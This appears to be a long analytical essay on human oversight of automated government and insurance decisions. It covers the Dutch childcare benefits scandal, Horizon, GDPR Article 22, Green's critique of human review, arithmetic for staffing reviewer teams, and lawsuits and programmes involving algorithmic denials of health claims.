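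Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year. The state advances €9,600, and the parents must pay the other €2,400 but have bank statements for only €2,000. If the allowance were cut in proportion, they would repay €1,600. Under the "all or nothing" approach, they had to repay the full €9,600, and the authority could go back five years.

More caseworkers applying this rule would have reached the same €9,600. Judges reached it too, even though they had far more time and independence than caseworkers. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the authority's approach until October 2019.

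From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Civil servants reviewed the high-risk applications by hand. They could look for mistakes in an application, but they could not see what its score was based on, so they had no way to tell that nationality had contributed to the score.

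One part of the scandal does fit the argument about minimal supervision. The authority recorded parents by default as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence if it had labelled them as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000. These parents then lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that nobody verified the fraudster labels, and that the authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

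Between 2012 and 2019 the authority gave 25,000 to 35,000 people a label of this kind, and a later review found 94% of the labels unjustified. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was, so the share of parents who were innocent may be lower. But requiring a caseworker to find and record evidence of intent in each file would have prevented many of these labels.

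More checking would therefore have helped with the negligence labels but not with the repayment rule, though both were part of the same scandal. An investigator has to ask separately for each kind of decision whether more checking would have helped.

| Main cause of the harm | Likely effect of more reviewers | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or unreasonable policy, as in Robodebt and the Dutch repayment rule | The same decisions, made more slowly | Legal advice that managers had to answer; power to depart from the rule |
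| Bad data, as with HMRC's travel records | Fewer errors, if reviewers had a second source | Access to that source before the decision |
| Faulty software, as with Horizon | Little, while reviewers had to trust its figures | Records of known bugs; an independent set of accounts |
| Hostile officials | Little, if the same managers judged their work | Reviewers from outside the unit |

Hostility was a factor in the Dutch case too. The Venice Commission reports that one anti-fraud team assumed 80% of the recipients it dealt with were "bad" and 20% "good". During the team's investigation of one childminding centre, the authorities unlawfully stopped allowances for whole groups of parents and eventually found no fraud. There also seem to have been internal instructions, from 2013, not to help the parents concerned. New reviewers would have had to disobey those instructions to do any good.

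### What the people in charge knew

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* warns against explaining a disaster by naming a check that would have prevented it, which is easy to do afterward. John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about accidents in computer systems, wrote it in response to a regulator's account of how the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. He argues that listing what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, given their goals and what they could see. An investigator should ask, for example, what made an engineer confident that the new software was on every server.

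Allspaw also warns about outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. He asks whether Knight's precautions would have seemed so poor if the firm had lost only $1,000. A departure from procedure doesn't prove much either, because people also depart from procedures on days when nothing goes wrong. Richard Cook commented on the post that people in laboratory studies still showed hindsight bias after being warned about it.

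All this is a good reason to distrust an investigator's later list of missed opportunities, but the reason is weaker when somebody identified the danger beforehand. Another reader pointed out that in 2010, two years before the loss, the regulator had required trading firms to have relevant risk controls. Allspaw replied that the rule left firms to decide what was "appropriate". Even so, people could see before the loss that such controls mattered.

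There were many early warnings in the Horizon case. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that the system could produce false losses, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it was in use. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could make such errors.

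That satisfies "knew or could have known" for the institution but does not establish what each person knew. The inquiry left its evidence on this for later volumes. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the remaining five volumes were still some months from being ready. Police have 53 people of interest and have interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They hope to send files to prosecutors in early 2028.

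In 2009 the Dutch State Advocate, who advises the government on law, recommended that the tax authority assess each parent's circumstances individually. The authority did not follow the advice. Case managers later warned about the effects of its policies, but senior managers either did not hear the warnings or ignored them. The authority's chief legal adviser set out serious problems in a 2017 memo, which Parliament did not receive in full until December 2020. According to the Venice Commission, ministers were apparently unaware of the scale of the problem. People inside the authority knew about the problems, but not everyone who could have changed the policy did.

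### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no one can change a decision or be held responsible for it. Typically, an organisation bases the decision on a rule book or standard procedure, and the staff who deal with the public can only apply it.

Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a note on the book, gives the example of a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff. A guest arrives and the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but can't hire cleaners, and the executive who made the cut never hears from the guest. Davies argues that a sink has to break the link between the person affected and the operation of the system. He also argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. On that principle, the clerk isn't accountable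 for the room.

This can suit the organisation well. The executive gets credit for the saving, while complaints stop at someone who cannot act on them. Nobody has to defend the decision to the people it hurt, and a manager who never hears from them can truthfully say he didn't know. Applying the premise about knowledge then requires asking who designed the complaints procedure and whether anyone told them it wasn't working. Dutch parents, for instance, could complain only through a telephone call centre.

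A sink doesn't prove bad intent. Fixed rules also stop officials from favouring their friends and protect clerks from people who shout at them. Sometimes no one made the harmful decision as such. Davies's example is Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines. Apparently nobody there explicitly decided to lie, but everyone understood that they had to keep their audience.

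### Who pays for a mistake

A company has a financial reason to check its decisions only when it bears enough of the cost of mistakes. Suppose a travel company's software cancels bookings that look fraudulent, and one cancellation in 20 is a mistake. Having a person review each cancellation costs $10, so catching one mistake costs $200 on average. Each mistake costs the traveller $1,000 and the company $50 in lost business.

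The check is worthwhile overall, because it costs $200 and prevents $1,050 of losses. But the company would spend $200 to save itself only $50, so it leaves the check out. If it had to compensate travellers in full, the same check would save it money. A company can therefore check too little without neglecting its own interests, and it may check very thoroughly for fraud it would have to pay for itself.

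A company can also neglect some of its users without anyone deciding to. The Pragmatic Engineer's author tried to get faults fixed for users who had contacted him personally. About 80% of the reports he looked into were requests for new features or misunderstandings, and sorting out the other 20% took a lot of time. Even when he found the cause of a real fault and documented it, his colleagues almost never fixed it. Their employers promoted people for raising revenue or cutting costs, and fixing a fault that affected fewer than one user in a thousand did neither.

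Some organisations gain from their errors. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) reports that the Post Office gained millions from postmasters who repaid supposed shortfalls. Freeths represented postmasters in court, so it isn't a neutral source, but the incentive is clear enough. The Dutch tax authority had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

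Money contributed to the harm in both cases, but not mainly through savings on reviewers' wages. An organisation that profits from false accusations could employ plenty of staff and direct them to collect from the people accused.

The cost of the mistakes may also become known too late to influence anyone's decisions. By the end of September 2026, Horizon compensation had reached about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is roughly £120,000 each. A manager who had expected such a bill in 2000 would have had strong reason to investigate the shortfalls.

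### Telling neglect from misjudgement

Someone investigating a particular failure can ask five questions, preferably of documents written before the harm became public:

1. **Did anyone warn of this kind of error, or propose this check, before the harm?** A remark that seems ominous only afterwards counts for little.
2. **Did the warning reach someone who could act on it?** If it didn't, find out who was responsible for passing it on.
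3. **Would the check have worked?** Reviewers would have needed information that the system lacked and the authority to change its decision.
4. **What reason did the decision-makers give for refusing?** An honest estimate of the risk, including the cost to the people affected, suggests misjudgement even if it turned out to be badly wrong. A calculation that covers only the organisation's savings suggests neglect.
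5. **What did they do when complaints arrived?** People who have made an honest mistake usually want to know about it.

Neglect was chosen only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and the decision-makers' refusal put savings ahead of a risk they understood. If the records are missing, their response to complaints is often the best evidence left. HMRC began restoring its wage check within about two months of the rollout, which suggests a bad decision more than settled indifference. The Post Office was still denying the problem in court nearly twenty years after the first complaints. By then it could no longer plausibly call this an honest misjudgement, although hiring more reviewers would not have been enough to fix the problem.

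## Deciding which decisions may run without a person

To avoid these failures, an organisation has to decide, before it builds anything, which decisions software may make alone. It needs to judge each kind of decision separately, because it might safely automate one and do great harm by automating another.

### Two decisions and five questions

Suppose an agency pays 200,000 people $700 a month each. Every April it raises the payment by a percentage that parliament sets, 3% this year. It also uses airline passenger records, as HMRC did, to identify people who seem to have moved abroad, and suspends their payments.

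| Question | Annual payment rise | Suspension for living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error, and can the agency undo it? | Using 2% instead of 3% costs each person $7 a month; one correction repays everybody | A family loses $700 at once; later repayment doesn't reverse an eviction |
| Can the affected person notice and prove it? | Few people would notice, but the published rate would prove it | Everyone notices, but some lack documents to prove where they live |
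| Does the rule need judgement? | No, only multiplication | Often; a long absence may be a hospital stay or a temporary job |
| Are the data fit for the purpose? | Yes, the agency's own payment records | Doubtful; the records can miss a return by ferry |
| How fast must the decision be? | The date is known months ahead | A month's delay costs at most $700 a case |

Even the payment rise, the obvious candidate for end-to-end automation, needs someone to check the rate and the total before the money goes out. Hardly anyone would notice a missing $7, so complaints probably won't reveal a mistake, but across 200,000 people the shortfall comes to $1.4 million a month. One person over the loop can do both checks without opening any individual files.

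Agencies may cite speed as a reason to act before a person has looked at a case. In HMRC's pilot, 61% of the suspended families turned out to be ineligible. At that rate, waiting a month on 1,000 flagged cases would cost this agency $427,000 in payments to people who had left, while suspending at once would withhold $273,000 from people who hadn't. The overpayments are the larger sum, but the agency can absorb them for a month and try to recover them, while a family without savings may miss the rent. Checking wage records before suspending would reduce the amount wrongly withheld and add little to the overpayments.

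Whether a decision needs judgement depends on the law or policy behind it, not on the software's specification. Any two people should apply a rule such as "earned more than $1,800 this month" in the same way, but a standard such as "intended to deceive" requires somebody to weigh the circumstances. Designers can make a standard look like a rule by picking a number to stand for it. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a €3,000 threshold for gross negligence, which was easy to automate but didn't measure negligence.

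Accurate data can also be unfit for a particular decision, as Robodebt's annual income totals were for working out fortnightly earnings.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. If the data can't establish the fact, or the rule needs judgement, a person should decide, even if software would be faster. If the rule and data are both sound but a mistake would be severe, software can propose the decision and give a person time to object before it takes effect.

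### Letting software grant but not refuse

An agency that can't afford to have a person review every case can assign its staff to the decisions where mistakes harm claimants most. In an asymmetric design, software grants the claims that clearly meet the conditions and passes the rest to a caseworker, so only a person may refuse a claim. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, grants some claims automatically. If the software grants a claim wrongly, the agency loses money, but it can budget for that loss.

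One weak point is the queue for caseworkers. Suppose the software grants 70,000 of 100,000 applications on the first day, and caseworkers can decide 500 a day. The last of the other 30,000 applicants wait 60 working days, or about three months, and receive no money in the meantime, although no one has refused them. Many may be eligible people with awkward records, such as the self-employed or those who have changed their names. An agency could even cut its staff so that the delay has the same effect as a refusal. Requiring it to pay applicants provisionally after a deadline would prevent that.

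Caseworkers also know that every file they receive has failed the automatic test, and they may come to see that as a sign of fraud. Mixing in some claims that the software would have granted could help, because staff would keep seeing ordinary cases and could check whether the software was right to grant them.

The agency also has to define refusal broadly, so that a person checks reductions, suspensions and recoveries as well as outright refusals. If software awards $400 to a claimant entitled to $700, the claimant has been denied $300. An automatic grant can also lead to an automatic demand for repayment, and the Dutch childcare scandal showed how much damage such a demand can do years after the payment.

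Finally, wrongly granting an application isn't always safer than wrongly refusing one. Fraudsters can learn which claims get through, so automatic payments need a cap. A wrongly granted firearms licence endangers other people, and when a school has a fixed number of places, giving one child a place denies it to another. In cases like these, the agency should have a person review the decisions that could cause serious harm, which may be the grants.

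### What the law requires

#### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as the loss of a benefit, or similarly significant effects. It does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents.

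*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice's judgment in the SCHUFA case, made it harder for an organisation to avoid the article by having a clerk sign whatever the computer produces. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and said its customers made the decisions. But the German court handling her case found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

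The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender generally would not know how the score worked. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The judges did not set a percentage for "strongly", so an organisation whose final decisions almost never differ from the software's output needs other evidence that its staff are really deciding.

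Breaking the rule can be expensive. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the process. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. The incidents dated from 2018 to 2022, so enforcement came much too late to replace drivers' lost income when they needed it.

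The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In early 2026 a draft compromise among member states left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

#### The UK's looser version

Britain has already relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework with safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the result "a right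 of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires a person with suitable training and the authority to change the outcome to consider each case before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement.

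These tests would catch a clerk who signs everything, but they might not have caught the problem at HMRC, where staff made each decision without the wage records. The ICO expects reviewers to understand a system's limitations and consider the data it used. Its listed criteria, which aren't exhaustive, don't explicitly require a second source of data.

The draft also excludes some simple rules. If software only applies a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept, it hasn't made a decision of its own. On a literal reading, the articles might also exclude the $1,800 earnings limit that stopped a woman's housing benefit in the earlier example, even though the ICO lists refusing a benefit as a significant decision. An agency would be wise to apply the safeguards anyway, since wrongly stopping a benefit does the same harm however simple the rule.

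The ICO planned to publish its final guidance on AI and automated decisions in summer 2026, and a statutory code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

#### AI systems, federal agencies and health insurers

The EU's AI Act regulates both how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so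 Article 14 might not cover another system like Robodebt.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the two institutions agreed on a new timetable in May 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

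Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links the human role to the likely impact of a decision. Its 2021 wording, quoted in Green (2022), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applied two requirements when the impact was likely to be high or very high. Federal agencies had to build in specific points for human intervention, and a human had to make the final decision. These requirements take severity into account, but they leave open whether the human would have the means to decide well.

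Some US states have passed health insurance rules that are stricter for denials than for approvals. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial that rests on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law doesn't require a doctor's review for approvals.

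The Arizona Legislature's earlier text would have banned using AI to deny such claims, but the final law never mentions AI. *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), from the Arizona Medical Association, the group behind the bill, still presents the law as protection against AI. The final wording is usefully broader, because an insurer can't escape it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. But the word "solely" lets a director rely heavily on the software, and the law sets no minimum time for a review. These gaps matter because insurers' denial systems can send doctors far more cases than they could read properly.

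### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Most of these rules assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined that assumption in 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test beforehand whether people and the algorithm worked well together.

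Green argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He cites research on police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

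His other objection is that a human check makes a bad tool look acceptable. Managers can adopt an algorithm they wouldn't trust on its own, then blame the person who was supposed to correct it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green finds a similar problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court let judges consult a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and the court's worries about errors and bias still apply to one that does.

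In 2022, Green fairly complained that a token human role was enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions and that no policy defined "meaningful". The SCHUFA ruling and the ICO's draft have since partly addressed these complaints. Practice has been slower to change, and the ICO's impact assessment (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

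### Making the agency justify the tool first

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which moves the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency must first rule out uses that would be unjust even if the algorithm were accurate such as, in his view, police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, the algorithm must pass rigorous tests for that task, be open to inspection and meet a standard that rises with the stakes.

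| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

The annual payment rise clearly belongs in the top left. Suspension for living abroad belongs in the bottom right, since it needs discretion and the data are weak. But ignoring the travel match altogether may be too strict. HMRC's pilot suggests that even a poor match can help investigators choose which cases to examine, provided they have other evidence to base the decision on.

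If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring it after launch. The agency publishes its justification and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. His models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology, and the US procedure under which agencies publish proposed regulations and respond to public comments.

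In *The Inscrutable Code*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) make a related proposal for Britain, where the government had used at least 55 automated systems, many of them poorly understood. They would require an impact assessment before the government buys a system or while it designs one, and would use audits to inform courts about challenged systems. They do not require public approval before the government uses a system.

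### How well the critique holds up

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who see a prediction and must guess whether it is right. Reviewers are more likely to judge correctly when they have information that the software lacks, as HMRC's experienced staff did when they looked up wages. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His presumption that oversight will fail unless the agency proves otherwise seems right for a clerk who sees only a score, but too pessimistic for one who can check the score against another good source.

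He also argues that some decisions need discretion because accurate prediction isn't all that matters. This is in some tension with how he identifies bad overrides, since many of the experiments measure whether people predict an outcome accurately. A judge who departs from a risk score for a reason the score omits could look mistaken in these experiments and still have made a defensible decision. This doesn't excuse overrides that disproportionately harm Black defendants.

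Requiring a person to review each decision can also limit the damage when that person catches nothing, because it slows the system down. Robodebt could not have sent its notices so quickly if compliance officers still had to read each file. But an agency can get around this limit by hiring more reviewers, as HMRC did with temporary staff.

Democratic approval is the less dependable half of Green's proposal. Voters may not care much about benefit claimants, or may want the government to be harsher with them. Elected leaders can also approve a scheme without understanding it. The Robodebt proposal given to Australia's Cabinet didn't mention income averaging. Publication would have helped, since lawyers and welfare groups could have asked how the department planned to calculate fortnightly earnings.

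Even a well-informed approval covers only the system the agency described. HMRC could have won a parliamentary committee's approval based on its pilot, but the rollout would still have used different checks, staff and data. Approval should therefore lapse when an agency changes the data or the human checks. Someone outside the project needs to be responsible for spotting such changes, because HMRC itself was slow to notice one of them.

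## Working out how many reviewers a system needs

Once an agency has decided which cases need a person to review them, it can estimate how many reviewers it needs. The estimate is mostly arithmetic, and the agency can make it before buying any software.

### From cases to reviewers

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 benefit claims a week, of which 1% are ineligible. Its software flags 90% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 4% of the rest.

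| | Claims a week | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Eligible | 99,000 | 3,960 | 95,040 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,860 | 95,140 |

If a proper review takes 12 minutes, the 4,860 flags take 972 hours. A reviewer who also has training, meetings and breaks might spend 30 hours a week on files, so the agency needs about 32 reviewers at work. If each reviewer is away for eight weeks a year, the agency has to employ about 38.

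As a formula:

Reviewers = N × [p × c + (1 − p) × f] × t ÷ h

Here N is the number of claims a week, p the share that are ineligible, c the share of ineligible claims that the software catches, and f the share of eligible claims it wrongly flags. A review takes t hours, and each reviewer has h hours a week for reviews.

The most important of these is usually f, because eligible claims far outnumber ineligible ones. Halving it to 2% cuts the flags to 2,880 and the team to 19. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% adds only 50 flags. A buyer who knows only that the software "catches 90% of ineligible claims" therefore can't estimate the staffing. The agency needs to run a pilot to measure f, and it should time reviewers who are doing the job properly, including their phone calls.

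### Three ways out of a shortage

Suppose the agency has money for only ten reviewers. Together they have 300 hours a week, or under four minutes for each flag. The agency can flag fewer claims, hire more staff or accept less scrutiny.

The table compares these options using invented but plausible figures. A 12-minute review clears 90% of the eligible people the software flags, while a 4-minute review clears 40%. Reviewers never clear an ineligible claim. A stricter software setting catches 60% of ineligible claims and wrongly flags 0.9% of eligible ones. Each reviewer costs $1,500 a week.

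| | Flags a week | Weekly staff cost | Ineligible claims found | Eligible people penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More staff (32) | 4,860 | $48,000 | 900 | 396 |
| Fewer flags (10 staff) | 1,491 | $15,000 | 600 | 89 |
| Less scrutiny (10 staff) | 4,860 | $15,000 | 900 | 2,376 |

Hiring 22 more people instead of flagging fewer claims costs $33,000 a week and finds another 300 ineligible claims, at $110 each. That is good value if each one would have cost the agency $700. But the larger team also penalises 307 more eligible people, because it reviews far more false positives and even careful reviewers make some mistakes.

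Less scrutiny looks best in the agency's accounts. Reviewers find as many ineligible claims as the full team would for less than a third of the cost, and the losses fall on 2,376 people a week who did nothing wrong. Some of them will appeal, which creates work for another department. A manager who reports only staff costs and ineligible claims found would have good reason to choose this option.

Better data can reduce the number of flagged claims without letting more ineligible ones through. If a reliable payroll check cleared a third of the false positives before anyone opened a file, the agency would need about nine fewer reviewers. HMRC had a check of this kind but postponed it when bringing in temporary staff.

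### Why backlogs grow so quickly

If the ten reviewers spend 12 minutes on each flag, they finish 1,500 a week and the backlog grows by 3,360. After ten weeks the backlog is 33,600 flags, which would take them more than 22 weeks to clear even if no new flags arrived.

A team that is only just large enough has a less obvious problem. In fact 32 reviewers can finish only 4,800 flags a week, so they fall behind by 60. One more reviewer lets them keep up, but not recover from a setback. Suppose a computer failure costs the team half a week's work:

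| Reviewers at work | Share of capacity in use | Backlog after the failure | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 98% | 2,385 | 26 weeks |
| 36 | 90% | 2,160 | 4 weeks |
| 40 | 81% | 1,860 | Under 2 weeks |

The backlogs are similar, but the team of 33 can clear only 90 extra flags a week, while the team of 40 can clear 1,140. A team catches up by using the spare hours that look wasteful in a normal week.

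Waits also grow when nothing goes wrong, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, which has one reviewer, the average wait is the review time multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). With 12-minute reviews, the average wait is 48 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 108 minutes at 90% and almost 20 working hours at 99%. A large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits at the same load, but these also rise steeply near full capacity. An agency with a single specialist for, say, claims in Somali should keep that person's load well below full capacity.

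### When a review takes seconds

Staff under pressure to avoid a backlog can shorten reviews until they barely examine each case. In a California lawsuit, people insured by Cigna, a large American health insurer, allege that its doctors used an algorithm called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to deny thousands of claims in batches. Citing a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, they say the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. At that speed a doctor could deny 3,000 claims an hour, compared with the five a doctor could review at 12 minutes each.

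The two sides' lawyers, Danas and Tishyevich (2025), set out the dispute in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up approvals and picks out claims whose diagnosis codes don't meet Cigna's coverage policies. According to Cigna, a doctor then looks at the procedure, code, policy and other basic information before signing a denial, and can reverse the denial on appeal.

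If Cigna's account is accurate, a very quick review is easier to believe but also less useful, because comparing a code with a policy takes only a moment and the software has already done it. A doctor adds something by considering what the code leaves out, which usually means reading the patient's records.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits. He let their claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation*, the lawyers, Morbey and Nicholson (2026), proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent everyone affected. The existing schedule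 put the trial in November 2027, so no court has yet decided how long the doctors spent or whether it was enough.

A similar lawsuit in Minnesota concerns UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs had private Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to deny them coverage.

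UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility and helps staff plan the discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict.

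Whether 122 doctors are enough depends on how many cases they receive. There are about 16 coordinators for each doctor. If every coordinator refers one case a day, a doctor working eight hours has half an hour per case. If every coordinator refers five, the doctor has six minutes per case. The program could also influence denials without any doctor seeing its output, since coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay. A patient predicted to recover quickly might be reviewed sooner, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement.

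The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the program. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the reviewers. Those documents should make it much clearer whether the doctors had the time and freedom to disagree.

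Most of the original claims are no longer part of the case because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining ones concern UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the promised reviews. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider group, and expected the case to be ready for trial about a year later.

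Both companies can say that a doctor made each denial, as state laws such as Arizona's require. To judge whether the doctors were really reviewing claims, an inspector needs to know how many claims each doctor received and how long they spent on them.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

In January 2026 Medicare began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial of AI-assisted checks in six states. Doctors either ask for approval before providing certain treatments, such as spinal injections for pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. A different technology company makes the decisions in each state. Its software can help approve a request quickly, but a clinician must review any request before the company refuses it on medical grounds, much as in the asymmetric design for benefit claims.

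The weakness is that Medicare pays the companies for refusals that stand and pays nothing for approvals. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the calculation. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $1,000 on average. CMS first deducts the share that its existing reviews would have refused anyway, say 10%, which leaves $900. The company gets 25% of that, or $225, for each refusal that stands. A quality score can reduce the payment by at most 10%, to $202.50.

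CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal. It also has to review every resubmission at its own expense. CMS audits decisions and can end a company's contract.

These safeguards may not be enough. Suppose each review costs the company $20. If the company wrongly refuses a request and the refusal stands, it gains $225. If the doctor resubmits successfully, the company gains nothing and spends another $20. Wrongful refusals are then profitable unless doctors overturn about 92% of them, before counting the risk of a bad audit. The company also saves money by employing fewer clinicians. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE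 un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme. Paying the same fee for approvals and refusals would remove that incentive.

The early results are worrying but hard to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reported that the records showed widespread delays and denials. EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. According to Healthcare Dive, CMS ordered Virtix to submit a correction plan because it had failed to meet the programme's 72-hour limit.

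In Texas, the company approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to Washington Post figures that AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, quoted from EFF's complaint. So people had to review 38 of every 100 requests, and they approved 22 of those. Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% nationally, but the rates aren't directly comparable because those plans cover far more kinds of treatment, and CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it thought them prone to fraud or misuse.

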